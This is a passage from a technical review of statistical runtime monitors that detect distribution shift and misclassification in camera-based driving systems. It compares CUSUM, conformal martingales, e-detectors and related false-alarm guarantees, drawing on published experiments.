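| Autoencoder with CUSUM | 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 17.91 |
| | 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 19.84 |
| | 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 18.65 |
| | 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 19.30 |
| | 20 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 17.63 |
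| | 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 18.46 |
| Distance to centre, sliding window | 5 | – | 8 | 2 | 15.12 |
| | 5 | – | 9 | 1 | 20.85 |
| | 10 | – | 12 | 1 | 14.38 |
| | 10 | – | 14 | 0 | 17.78 |
| | 20 | – | 16 | 1 | 12.02 |
| | 20 | – | 17 | 0 | 13.29 |

All the delays are about a second or less. The rain setting rose by at most 0.5 per frame, or 9 points in 18 frames, so the monitors usually raised the alarm when the rain was only slightly heavier than in training. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022), a longer article on the same system, reports that the autoencoder's scores for nominal and rainy frames overlapped by about 32%, so any threshold on single frames would have caused many errors. Combining frames with CUSUM almost eliminated the false alarms.

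The table probably overstates how well the monitors perform. Cai and Koutsoukos chose δ and τ by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, and they mention no separate set of episodes for this search. Small changes to the settings can also change the results. In the 2022 article, the sliding-window monitor with N = 10 missed one of the 92 rainy episodes when τ was 15 rather than the 14 used in the table.

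The test also covered only about 13 minutes of nominal driving, in 108 episodes of roughly 7 seconds each. If the true false-alarm rate were 2.7% per episode, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 108 episodes would still be about 5%. The experiment therefore can't rule out a rate near 2.7%, which would mean an unnecessary emergency stop about every four minutes. By the same calculation, seeing no misses in 92 episodes is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%, and that figure applies only to the kind of simulated rain tested.

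The 2022 article adds a test on recordings from a real Ford test car, with 50 nominal and 50 non-nominal episodes of 20 seconds each. At every reported setting, the monitors raised no false alarms and missed at most one non-nominal episode. The basic monitors took 10 to 14 frames to raise an alarm, which is up to two seconds at this camera's 7 frames per second. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the departure from nominal conditions was large, since the monitors were trained on a cloudy motorway drive and tested on sunny residential streets. The nominal episodes again amount to only 17 minutes.

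### Fisher's method and the order of frames

Fisher's method combines a fixed number of p-values into a single one. For n p-values, the statistic is

T = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, T follows a chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. For example, the p-values 0.04, 0.10 and 0.06 give T = 2 × (3.22 + 2.30 + 2.81) = 16.7. With 6 degrees of freedom, the probability of a value at least this large is about 0.01. Together, the three p-values are fairly strong evidence, even though only one is below 0.05.

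*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) uses Fisher's method in a monitor that checks the order of frames. Suppose a camera freezes and repeatedly sends the same picture of a clear road. Every frame is nominal, so a monitor that scores frames separately may miss the fault, no matter how it combines the scores. Detecting the fault requires comparing frames with one another. Similarly, a single frame doesn't show which way a skidding car is sliding.

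CODiT scores 16 frames at a time. Kaur and colleagues train a network to recognise whether a nominal clip has been played at double speed, shuffled, reversed, reversed only in the second half, or left unchanged. To do so, the network must learn how nominal scenes change from frame to frame. At run time, the monitor applies one of these five treatments at random to the latest clip and uses the network's prediction error as the nonconformity score. It repeats this n times, converts each error to a p-value, and combines the p-values with Fisher's method. If the camera freezes, the shuffled, reversed and unchanged clips are identical, so the network cannot tell them apart.

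In one test, Kaur and colleagues added gradually worsening rain, fog, snow or darkness to clear-weather drives from CARLA. CODiT's AUROC was 99.7% for fog, 96.7% for snow and 98.9% at night. One autoencoder monitor did slightly better on snow, with 97.5%. Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder monitor, which had a perfect record in the braking experiment, scored 52%, 53% and 51% respectively, close to guessing. Kaur and colleagues may not have tuned a competing method as carefully as its inventors would, but the gap suggests that the earlier result depends heavily on the scenes and settings.

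CODiT detected fog and snow in the first non-nominal clip and darkness after 1.4 clips on average, at a threshold where 5% of nominal clips also set off an alarm. On real videos of skidding cars, a version with five p-values reached an AUROC of 90.8%, compared with 85% to 88% when the network learned only three of the five changes. Using more p-values improves detection but takes more time. Each p-value takes about 3 milliseconds, so computing the 20 used in the weather test one after another would take 60 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

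Kaur and colleagues also prove that the false-alarm probability for a single clip is no higher than the chosen level. The proof treats the n p-values as independent because the monitor draws the changes and the calibration clips separately each time, but all n come from the same 16 frames. If a nominal clip is hard for the network, perhaps because the car is waiting at a red light and nothing is moving, most of the p-values will be low, and Fisher's method will overstate the evidence. In the earlier example, if three p-values of 0.06 all had the same cause, the combined value should still be 0.06, but Fisher's method would give about 0.01.

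Kaur and colleagues measured false-alarm rates with five p-values, and the average rate matched the target for targets between 5% and 50%. This is only partly reassuring, because a vehicle needs much lower rates and the weather test used 20 p-values.

### What correlation between frames does to the evidence

Most of the picture hardly changes from one frame to the next. If a roadside sign raises the score of one frame, it will probably raise the scores of the next ten as well. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the p-value changes only every ten frames. A p-value of 0.01 or less will then occur about once every 50 seconds of nominal driving and last for half a second. In that half second, the value of the martingale with e = 0.5 is multiplied by almost 10 million, because the calculation counts one repeated p-value as ten independent ones.

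The braking experiment offers some evidence of this. The sliding-window monitor with N = 20 and τ = 16 raises an alarm when M exceeds about 8.9 million. If frames were independent, the probability of a nominal window reaching that value would be at most 1 in 8.9 million. The 108 nominal episodes contain about 15,000 windows, so the expected number of false alarms would be below 0.002, yet there was one. Correlation between frames could explain it, but so could a p-value of exactly zero, which makes M infinite and is possible when the p-value formula omits the added 1.

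Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge the problem. In 2020 they argued that, within a short window, consecutive frames differ mainly by random noise and are therefore roughly exchangeable. For the 2022 article, they measured how the correlation between frames' scores changed with the time between them. In the braking system, it fell below 0.1 when the frames were more than 9 apart, and they used this to justify a window of at least 10. A longer window adds distinct information, but its neighbouring frames are as correlated as before, and the product still treats them as separate evidence. Keeping only every tenth frame would largely remove the correlation but leave just two frames per second to judge. In practice, their method tolerates the correlation because they set the threshold on whole simulated episodes, whose frames are correlated in the same way as those in later tests. This works as long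 as real driving has similar correlations.

CODiT avoids part of the problem by treating a clip as one observation. Kaur and colleagues take only one calibration clip from each recorded drive, so the calibration clips are independent but few. The weather test had 13 calibration clips, so no p-value could fall below 1/14, or about 0.07. During a drive, each clip shares 15 of its 16 frames with the next one, so false alarms will tend to cluster. Kaur and colleagues note that extending their guarantee to a sequence of clips would require a new calibration set for every clip, which is impractical in real time.

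A monitor can include the correlation in its description of nominal driving. Guo and Su (2025) found that prediction errors for other vehicles switch between a low mode, for instance on an open road, and a high mode in dense traffic. With a single threshold, a monitor is either too sensitive in the high mode or too slow in the low one. Their version of CUSUM estimates the current mode and keeps a separate total and threshold for each. In simulations with persistent modes, this reduced the worst-case average delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps. It made almost no difference when the mode never changed.

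*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) models the switching itself. Its monitor examines pairs of consecutive errors, so it can detect unusual sequences of errors even if each error is of ordinary size. It groups 50 steps into a block, measures how far the block's distribution of pairs is from the nominal one, and feeds this distance into a CUSUM test. On three datasets of real traffic, with small artificial shifts added to the vehicles' paths, it cut the detection delay by 15% to 35% compared with the best earlier sequential test. The method has mathematical guarantees for correlated data, provided that its model of the switching is right.

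Neither monitor transfers directly to a camera classifier. A car can measure its prediction errors a few seconds later, once the other vehicles have moved, but it never receives the correct label for a camera frame. An engineer could use nonconformity scores instead of errors, though these papers don't test that. Blocks of 50 frames would also be slow for braking, since each lasts 2.5 seconds at 20 frames per second.

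*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with CODiT, drops the assumption of exchangeability. Its monitor predicts how close a vehicle will come to breaking a safety rule and gives a range for the prediction. Whenever the outcome falls outside the range, the monitor widens later ranges; otherwise it narrows them slightly. Over a long period, the share of outcomes outside the range approaches the chosen level for any kind of data, correlated or not. The method again requires outcomes that the vehicle can observe afterwards.

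### One calibration set for thousands of frames

Even if the frames were independent, their p-values would not be, because the monitor compares every frame with the same calibration set. Suppose the calibration images have slightly lower scores than nominal images usually do. The p-values of later nominal frames will then tend to be slightly low, averaging perhaps 0.48 instead of 0.5. This hardly matters for a single frame, but a martingale that bets on small, steady deviations can grow large over thousands of nominal frames.

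*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a remedy by Shaer and colleagues that charges the gambler a fee for every bet. The fee depends on how far the calibration set could plausibly be from the true nominal distribution, so a bet gains only when the deviation exceeds that distance. With the braking experiment's 2,040 calibration images and 95% confidence, a standard bound puts the distance at 0.03. A lasting shift in the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.48 caused by calibration error would then earn nothing, but neither would a real departure of the same size.

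*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) corrects exactly for the dependence between ranks that a shared calibration set creates. If the first hundred frames have mostly ranked high among the calibration scores, the next one probably will too, even under nominal conditions. The paper derives the probability of each possible rank given all earlier ranks, and the gambler bets against those probabilities instead of assuming that every rank is equally likely. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses one frozen reference set and relies on measured false-alarm rates rather than a proof that the martingale remains valid. Its simulated nominal streams are scores drawn from that same set, so they cannot reveal errors that arise when the set is unrepresentative.

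Liu and colleagues also address the slow reaction after a long nominal period. With the earlier betting method, the typical delay became about nine times longer when the shift came after 4,000 nominal inputs, or 200 seconds of video at 20 frames per second. Their method divides the starting money among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so the one who starts just after the shift has not yet lost anything. After 4,000 to 8,000 nominal inputs, this method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier martingales, both on synthetic data and on photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur.

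Other successors are designed to avoid alarms for harmless changes. *WATCH* (2025) uses weighted p-values so that a monitor can adapt to mild shifts, raise an alarm for severe ones and help find the cause. A car's monitor could, for example, adapt to the gradual change from morning to afternoon light but still raise an alarm in a snowstorm.

Liu and colleagues still assume that successive inputs are independent, as Cai and Koutsoukos's original martingale did. Their correction accounts for errors in the calibration set, but not for the correlation between frames when, for example, a road sign stays in view for 40 of them. To use their method on video, an engineer would first have to sample frames further apart or model that correlation.

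## Which false-alarm guarantees survive hours of operation?

At 20 frames per second, a monitor tests 72,000 frames in an hour of driving. A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would produce 720 false alarms in that hour, and the 5% rate common in benchmarks would produce 3,600. A car that brakes after every alarm needs a rate closer to one per 1,000 hours, or one in 72 million frames. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would have about one false alarm a day.

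With n calibration images, a single-frame conformal test's p-value never falls below 1/(n + 1), so an ordinary calibration set is too small to certify the low per-frame false-alarm rate that hours of operation require.

| False-alarm rate per frame | False alarms per hour | Smallest usable calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,600 | 19 images |
| 1% | 720 | 99 |
| 1 in 72,000 | 1 | 71,999 |
| 1 in 72 million | 0.001 | 71,999,999 |

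For the last row, engineers would have to record 1,000 hours of nominal driving, as long as the car should drive between false alarms. Combining frames avoids this requirement. If p-values are independent, the probability that five in a row are all 0.01 or less is one in ten billion, and a p-value of 0.01 requires only 99 calibration images. Tests that combine frames offer one of two guarantees, which permit quite different behaviour over a long drive.

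### The chance of ever raising a false alarm

The martingales described earlier represent a gambler who starts with 1 unit and makes fair bets that the frames are not nominal. Ville's inequality limits how often such a gambler gets rich. While inputs are nominal, the probability that the fortune M ever reaches b is at most 1/b. The proof is short:

1. Let the gambler stop as soon as M reaches b, or at frame n if that hasn't happened by then.
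2. The bets are fair, so the expected fortune on stopping is still 1.
3. Let q be the probability that M reached b. In that case the gambler holds at least b, and otherwise at least 0, so 1 ≥ q × b and q ≤ 1/b.
4. This holds for every n, so it also holds without a time limit.

With a threshold of 100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the car drives. But this bound applies to a single run of the martingale. If the monitor resets M to 1 at the start of every half-hour trip, a 1% chance per trip allows one false alarm in 50 hours. To reduce that to one in 1,000 hours, the engineer needs a threshold of 2,000, which limits the chance to 1 in 2,000 per trip.

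### The average time to a false alarm

The other guarantee concerns the average run length (ARL), the expected time to the first false alarm. A target of 1,000 hours is an ARL of 72 million frames. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, explain why no monitor can have both a finite ARL and a small chance of ever raising a false alarm. If 99% of nominal runs never end in an alarm, those runs are infinitely long, so the average is infinite too. A monitor with a finite ARL is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

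An average can also hide early alarms. Suppose a monitor tosses a coin when the car starts, raises an alarm immediately on heads, and waits 144 million frames on tails. Its ARL is about 72 million frames, yet half of its runs begin with an emergency stop. To exclude such monitors, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas add a second condition, which their own procedures satisfy:

P(false alarm within the first m frames) ≤ m / γ

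Here γ is the guaranteed ARL. If γ is 72 million, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1% in the first hour and 1% in the first ten hours. The coin-tossing monitor fails this condition at the first frame.

### Restarting the evidence with e-detectors

A single gambler who has been betting since the car started reacts slowly to non-nominal inputs. With the earlier bet of e = 0.5, an hour of nominal driving delays the alarm by about 8,600 frames, or more than seven minutes.

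An e-detector avoids this by letting a new gambler join at every frame with 1 unit, because the departure could begin at any frame. The monitor adds up all the gamblers' fortunes and raises an alarm when the total reaches γ. The ARL is then at least γ. If the alarm is false, all the bets were fair, so the expected total at the alarm equals the expected amount the gamblers brought, which is 1 unit per frame. Since the total at the alarm is at least γ, the expected number of frames must be at least γ. If the monitor stops no later than frame m, the gamblers have brought at most m units, which gives the bound on early alarms.

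The monitor doesn't have to track each gambler separately. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, give the update for the total, known as the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic:

M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × multiplier for frame t, starting from M₀ = 0

The added 1 is the newcomer's starting stake. When e = 0.5, a nominal frame typically shrinks existing fortunes by 18%. If every nominal frame did this, M would settle near 5 instead of sinking towards zero. Replacing the sum with the largest single fortune gives a form of CUSUM.

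The same construction can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give each new gambler a smaller stake, with the stakes adding up to 1 over unlimited time, so Ville's inequality applies to the total. The table shows how long the monitor takes to respond when an hour of nominal driving is followed by a departure in which every p-value is 0.01. It assumes independent p-values and e = 0.5, with the shrinking stakes proportional to k^(−1.1) for the gambler who joins at frame k.

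| Test | Guarantee | Frames until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One gambler, threshold 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | about 8,600 |
| Newcomers with shrinking stakes, threshold 100 | The same | about 11 |
| Newcomers with equal stakes, threshold 72 million | ARL of at least 1,000 hours | about 11 |

Eleven frames take just over half a second. When the evidence is weaker, with every p-value at 0.1, the last monitor needs about 36 frames, or 1.8 seconds.

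Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the problem with a single gambler is general. In one of their examples, the gambler bets with the true post-change distribution, but when the change comes late, the detection delay is still at least 9% of the time before the change. Earlier conformal versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts can also be slow, with delays that grow like the square root of the ARL. For an ARL of 72 million frames, the square root is about 8,500 frames, or seven minutes, though the actual delay also depends on a constant factor.

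One cause is that these versions restart the total fortune but not its division among bets. After a long nominal period, most of the remaining money is on the bet that lost least, which may be the wrong one for the change that follows. The new procedure divides the money afresh at every restart. In simulations where scores rose by 1.2 standard deviations, it responded to the latest change tested about 350 times faster than the single martingale.

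When γ is large, the delay of the new ARL procedure approaches ln(γ)/D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence against the nominal distribution from one post-change frame. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no detector with the same guarantee can improve on this rate in their setting. With γ at 72 million, ln(γ) is about 18, so a departure with D = 1 takes about 18 frames to detect and one with D = 0.1 takes about 180 frames, or 9 seconds. Raising the target from 1,000 to 10,000 hours adds only 2.3 to ln(γ), so making false alarms much rarer would add little delay if frames really were independent.

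### How much a fixed calibration set can support

The procedures of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas add every new frame to the calibration set after testing it. This makes the p-values exactly independent when the frames are exchangeable, but after a departure the foggy frames enter the set and make later fog look more normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* keeps the calibration set fixed and corrects for its repeated use. With n calibration images, a new frame can take any of n + 1 ranks, and if inputs are nominal the probability of rank j at frame t is

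(1 + number of earlier frames with rank j) / (n + t)

With 99 calibration images, the first frame has a 1% chance of scoring higher than all of them. If three of the first ten frames did so, the chance for the eleventh is 4/110, or 3.6%. Bets at the odds given by these probabilities are exactly fair, so Ville's inequality holds for a calibration set of any size.

The correction also weakens real signals. If a departure is present from the first frame, the average signal per frame shrinks roughly in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t). With the 2,040 calibration images from the braking experiment, it halves after about 100 seconds. The paper proves that a calibration set of fixed size caps the power of every distribution-free test. Intuitively, however long the drive, it adds evidence only about the current distribution, and the n calibration images remain the only evidence of what nominal inputs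 look like.

Within that limit, the choice of bet affects which changes the test detects and how soon. One version bets that scores will be generally higher or lower than before, and another that they will be more spread out or more concentrated. In all the synthetic settings taken from Shaer and colleagues' work, the first version reached 80% detection sooner than their fee-based method. The second also detected symmetric changes in spread, which the fee-based method had almost no power to detect during the period studied.

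Zhou and colleagues let the bettor change the score while the monitor runs. At each step, the bettor uses past inputs to propose a function f that should be large if a suspected change has occurred. If recent images seem blurry, for example, f could measure blur. The return on the bet is the value of f for the new input minus the average of f over the calibration set. On three real streams of text or images, including data from software that drafts clinical notes, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

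Their ARL guarantee is only asymptotic, so it becomes exact as the calibration set grows. In their experiments, 30 calibration examples were enough, which is encouraging for short runs. But the theorem keeps the target ARL fixed while the calibration set grows, so it doesn't show that 30 images would support a target of 72 million frames. An error in the calibration average can give the bettor a small unfair advantage on every frame, and these advantages multiply over a long drive.

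### Guarantees that don't compare frames with a calibration set

A monitor can avoid exchangeability altogether by testing a different null hypothesis. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, monitor software that follows one object through a video. They rate its tracking quality q between 0 and 1 at each frame, for instance by how well the predicted box overlaps the true one. The null hypothesis is that the expected quality, given everything that has happened so far, never falls below a tolerance ε. Each frame multiplies the evidence by

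1 + λ(ε − q)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from past frames only. Under the null hypothesis the multiplier averages at most 1, however strongly successive frames depend on one another, so Ville's inequality applies. With their tolerance of 0.55 for box overlap and the largest bet they allow, a frame with q = 0 multiplies the evidence by 1.5. Eight such frames take it past 20, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm probability.

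The experiment used two trackers and 50 videos from each of four collections. Average video length ranged from 15 to 84 seconds across the collections, so the results provide no direct evidence about hours of operation. The version that uses true boxes also needs a source for them. Another version replaces q with the tracker's own confidence, but its guarantee then applies to confidence rather than q, and the test has no basis for raising an alarm when the tracker confidently follows the wrong car.

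*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a controlled system. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't increase on average as the system moves. If these conditions hold and B starts at 0.01, Ville's inequality gives at least a 99% chance that the system never enters an unsafe state. When engineers learn B from data, it may increase on average in practice, so the monitor bets that B will rise and multiplies its evidence by 1 + λ × (change in B) at each step.

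This test needs neither a calibration set nor exchangeable data. Cao and colleagues also tried it on a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The monitor, combined with a predefined intervention, reduced the number of unsafe runs and added an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step. An alarm means that the data contradict the certificate, but it does not predict that the robot is about to do something unsafe.

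The false-alarm bound applies to each episode separately, so a 5% level with one-minute episodes permits up to three false alarms an hour on average. The monitor also needs the system's state as an input. In the braking car, the distance to the obstacle comes from the camera network, so an error in that network could make B look safe when the car is too close.

### One image from each taxi run

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) shows how researchers can make exchangeability plausible, using a simulated aircraft that follows the centre line of a runway by camera. A small neural network had to pick the more recent of two images, one old and one new. If conditions haven't changed, any network is right half the time. The paper's martingale multiplies the evidence by 1.46 for a correct guess and by 0.54 for a wrong one, so 13 correct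 guesses in a row are enough to pass a threshold of 100.

The network was trained on morning and afternoon images, and the test images moved gradually from evening into night. Over 100 trials, the monitor raised an alarm after 14.45 steps on average and never missed the change. A conformal martingale based on distances between images took 161.18 steps and missed the change in 34 trials. The same martingale with features from a pretrained network took 37.44 steps and missed the change once. In 300 trials without any change, the monitor raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.67%, which is consistent with the guaranteed 1%.

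Each step in this experiment is an entire taxi run. A run produced about 30 images, but Luo and colleagues used only one, chosen at random, because images from the same run are strongly correlated. Their monitor can warn an airline over successive flights that conditions are drifting. They explicitly don't intend it to trigger an intervention during a run, but the braking car needs a monitor that can intervene while the car is moving.

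### What happens when nominal data are not exchangeable

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested a monitor on closely related data. They used models that forecast quantities such as electricity use and road traffic 96 steps ahead. In an arrangement they call self-monitored adaptation, a small online learner corrected the forecasts using their recent errors, and a conformal martingale monitored the same errors for harmful changes. The monitor's nominal false-alarm probability was 5%, but it raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs to which they had added no corruption.

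E-detectors did no better when Han and colleagues replayed the p-values from 405 uncorrupted runs through a Shiryaev–Roberts and a CUSUM e-detector. Both raised alarms in all 405 runs at thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. At 10,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts detector raised a median of 320 alarms per run across 135 of these runs, whereas dividing the run lengths by the threshold suggests only about one to five. This gap is too large to be explained by the fact that the ARL guarantee formally covers only the first alarm.

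The 405 runs come from only five recorded data streams, combined with different forecasting models, settings and random seeds. Real weather and traffic also change over time, so some alarms may have been correct rejections of exchangeability, even if nothing harmful had happened. Successive 96-step forecasts are scored against windows that share 95 of their 96 values. Han and colleagues obtained clearer evidence about the cause from a controlled simulation, using random data with no change in distribution to compare scores based on fresh values with scores based on shared ones. At most 3 of 60 runs should have produced a false alarm, but 58 or 59 did with shared values, compared with 2 or 3 with fresh values.

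This study involved forecasts rather than images, but video monitors can create the same overlap, as Kaur and colleagues' *CODiT* does with successive clips. The failure also occurred without online adaptation. When Han and colleagues removed the learner and tested the original forecasting models' errors, the martingale still crossed its threshold in all 45 runs.

Some obvious remedies helped only partly. Even with the threshold raised from 20 to 100 million, 80 of 90 runs still crossed it. The weighted martingale from *WATCH* crossed its threshold in all 180 runs where it was tried. A conventional CUSUM test with a threshold adjusted for correlation still raised alarms in 144 of 180. Monitoring only every 96th score cut the number of runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11. Most of that improvement came from testing far fewer scores, since the alarm rate per score fell by only 17% to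 42%.

Adaptation also hid real changes. Han and colleagues added a lasting shift and ran an e-detector with a threshold of 400. It detected the shift within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it tested the frozen model's errors, and in none when it tested the adapted model's errors. If a car's classifier learns during operation, its monitor should therefore keep a frozen copy of the classifier for comparison.

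### Which guarantees apply to the camera

The sequential guarantees differ mainly in what must be true during nominal operation.

| Test | What it bounds | What nominal operation must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal martingale with a growing calibration set | Chance of any false alarm | All frames are exchangeable |
| *Predictive Rank Martingales* | Chance of any false alarm | Calibration and new frames are independent and have the same distribution |
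| Bhattacharyya and Ramdas | Either that chance or the ARL, depending on the stakes | Frames are independent and have the same distribution |
| Zhou and colleagues | ARL, approximately | The same, with a large enough calibration set |
| Luo and colleagues | Chance of any false alarm | Episodes are exchangeable |
| Monroy Muñoz and colleagues | Chance of any false alarm in a video | Expected quality, given the past, stays above the tolerance |
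| Cao and colleagues | Chance of any false alarm in an episode | The barrier value doesn't rise on average, given the past |

Only the last two allow arbitrary dependence between frames, and both need a measurement that a camera classifier doesn't normally have. An engineer could substitute the classifier's confidence, but a lorry that blocks the view for 40 frames can lower the expected confidence during ordinary driving. The null hypothesis would then be false, and an alarm would be statistically correct but unwanted.

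Testing fewer frames reduces the dependence between tests but slows detection. If the braking monitor tests only every tenth frame, an ARL of 1,000 hours corresponds to 7.2 million tests. The Shiryaev–Roberts detector from the earlier example would then need about ten tests, each with a p-value of 0.01, to raise an alarm. Those tests take roughly five seconds. A car at 90 km/h travels about 125 metres in that time, which is more than the initial distance to the stationary car in the experiment.

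Even widely spaced frames from one drive have a lot in common. A calibration set may combine many days and streets, whereas an hour's drive into a low sun produces thousands of frames with similar glare. Each frame could be nominal, yet together they aren't exchangeable with the calibration set, and a powerful sequential test will eventually detect that. Engineers therefore can't derive a camera monitor's false-alarm rate from these theorems alone and have to measure it on complete drives. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of nominal driving without a false alarm.

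## Should the monitor look for unfamiliar inputs or for wrong outputs?

Researchers disagree about what a monitor should test, because an input can be unfamiliar without causing an error. After a car has driven into a low sun for an hour, an alarm may be statistically correct, but the car gains nothing by braking if the classifier has labelled every frame correctly. Some researchers test whether inputs are unfamiliar, which requires only nominal data and no guesses about which errors the classifier will make. Others test whether an output is wrong, or whether errors have become too frequent, because classifiers get many unfamiliar inputs right and many familiar ones wrong.

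The choice changes which alarms count as false:

| Frame | Classifier's label | Alarm, if the target is unfamiliar inputs | Alarm, if the target is wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: pedestrian at noon | Correct | False | False |
| Familiar: pedestrian at noon | Wrong | False | Correct |
| Unfamiliar: pedestrian in fog | Correct | Correct | False |
| Unfamiliar: dog on the road | Wrong | Correct | Correct |

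The same algorithm can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs. Guérin and colleagues treat these targets as two ways of grading a monitor, and call the detection of wrong outputs "out-of-model-scope detection". Dario and colleagues instead reserve the name "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input, because an unusual value inside the network could come from an unusual image or from the network's error on an ordinary one.

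### What a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss

Guérin and colleagues measured the gap with classifiers for three small-image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each dataset with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three came from adversarial attacks. With two network designs, this gave 54 test cases.

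They first simulated an ideal detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. This is easy to do offline because the experimenter knows where each image came from. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, every label the classifier gave them was wrong by definition, so the detector caught all of those errors. It still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also mislabelled some familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered images or attacks, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

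In a car the gap could be much wider, because unfamiliar frames are rarer than in these tests. Suppose 1% of frames are unfamiliar, and the classifier errs on half of those and on 2% of the rest. An ideal detector of unfamiliar frames would catch only about a fifth of the errors.

The team also compared six real monitors, pair by pair, across the 54 cases. Four used the classifier's output (softmax confidence and energy, each with and without ReAct, which clips the largest values in the last layer). The other two were the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training images and raises an alarm when a new image's features fall outside them. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but it did not lead when the target was unfamiliar images. ReAct's benefit was also clearer for errors than for unfamiliar images. An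 engineer who picks a monitor from an OOD benchmark may therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. Guérin and colleagues set each threshold with knowledge of the answers, so the comparison shows most of the monitors at their best.

Whether the monitor targets unfamiliar inputs or wrong outputs also affects which training images engineers should use to build it. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs should accept these images because they are familiar, but a monitor for wrong outputs should not learn to treat them as safe. Leaving such images out made the boxes tighter and raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

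### Scores that mix the two up

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's scores do not measure unfamiliarity. A classifier can reasonably assign low confidence to a photograph of a dog beside a cat, even if the photograph comes from the same collection as the training data. On ImageNet, confidence-based scores separated such ambiguous familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar images also often receive high confidence. Thresholds on these scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 networks and several test sets.

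Distances between features fail for another reason. When Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network had not learned features that distinguish dogs from cats because its training task did not require them.

Even a perfect model of the nominal images cannot show which scores are more likely to come from unfamiliar ones. In the earlier example, nominal scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar scores follow one centred on 2. Scores of −2 and 2 are equally rare in nominal data, but 2 is about 7 times as likely under the unfamiliar curve as under the nominal one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely.

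The result on ambiguous images is less troubling for a monitor that looks for errors, since a classifier is more likely to be wrong about them. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) tested many scores on several kinds of distribution shift, including photographs that show two known objects. One version of the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 95.6% on corrupted images but 26.1% on the two-object photographs, far below chance. Softmax confidence had 78.6% and 71.9%, respectively. The benchmark also scores error detection separately, but for corrupted images it compares only misclassified corrupted images with correctly classified clean ones. Both targets agree on those two rows of the table above, so the test leaves out the cases where they disagree.

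Newer monitors still have trouble separating hard images from unfamiliar ones. *TERMon* (2026), a monitor for small devices, flagged 13.6% of house-number images given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Some difficult CIFAR-10 images produced much the same internal signals as the house numbers. The monitor is meant to detect lasting changes, and the paper does not claim that it reliably detects single unfamiliar inputs.

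### Eleven alarms about a stop sign

A monitor can measure unfamiliarity and still be tuned to find errors. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) stored the on-off patterns described earlier, but only those from correctly classified training images. They then used labelled validation images to increase γ, the number of neurons in which a new pattern may differ from the closest stored one, so that a larger share of the alarms would fall on errors. They did this for two networks, one classifying handwritten digits and the other German traffic signs, though for the traffic signs they built the monitor only for the stop sign.

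| γ | Traffic signs: alarms | Of these, on errors | Digits: alarms | Of these, on errors | Share of all digit errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
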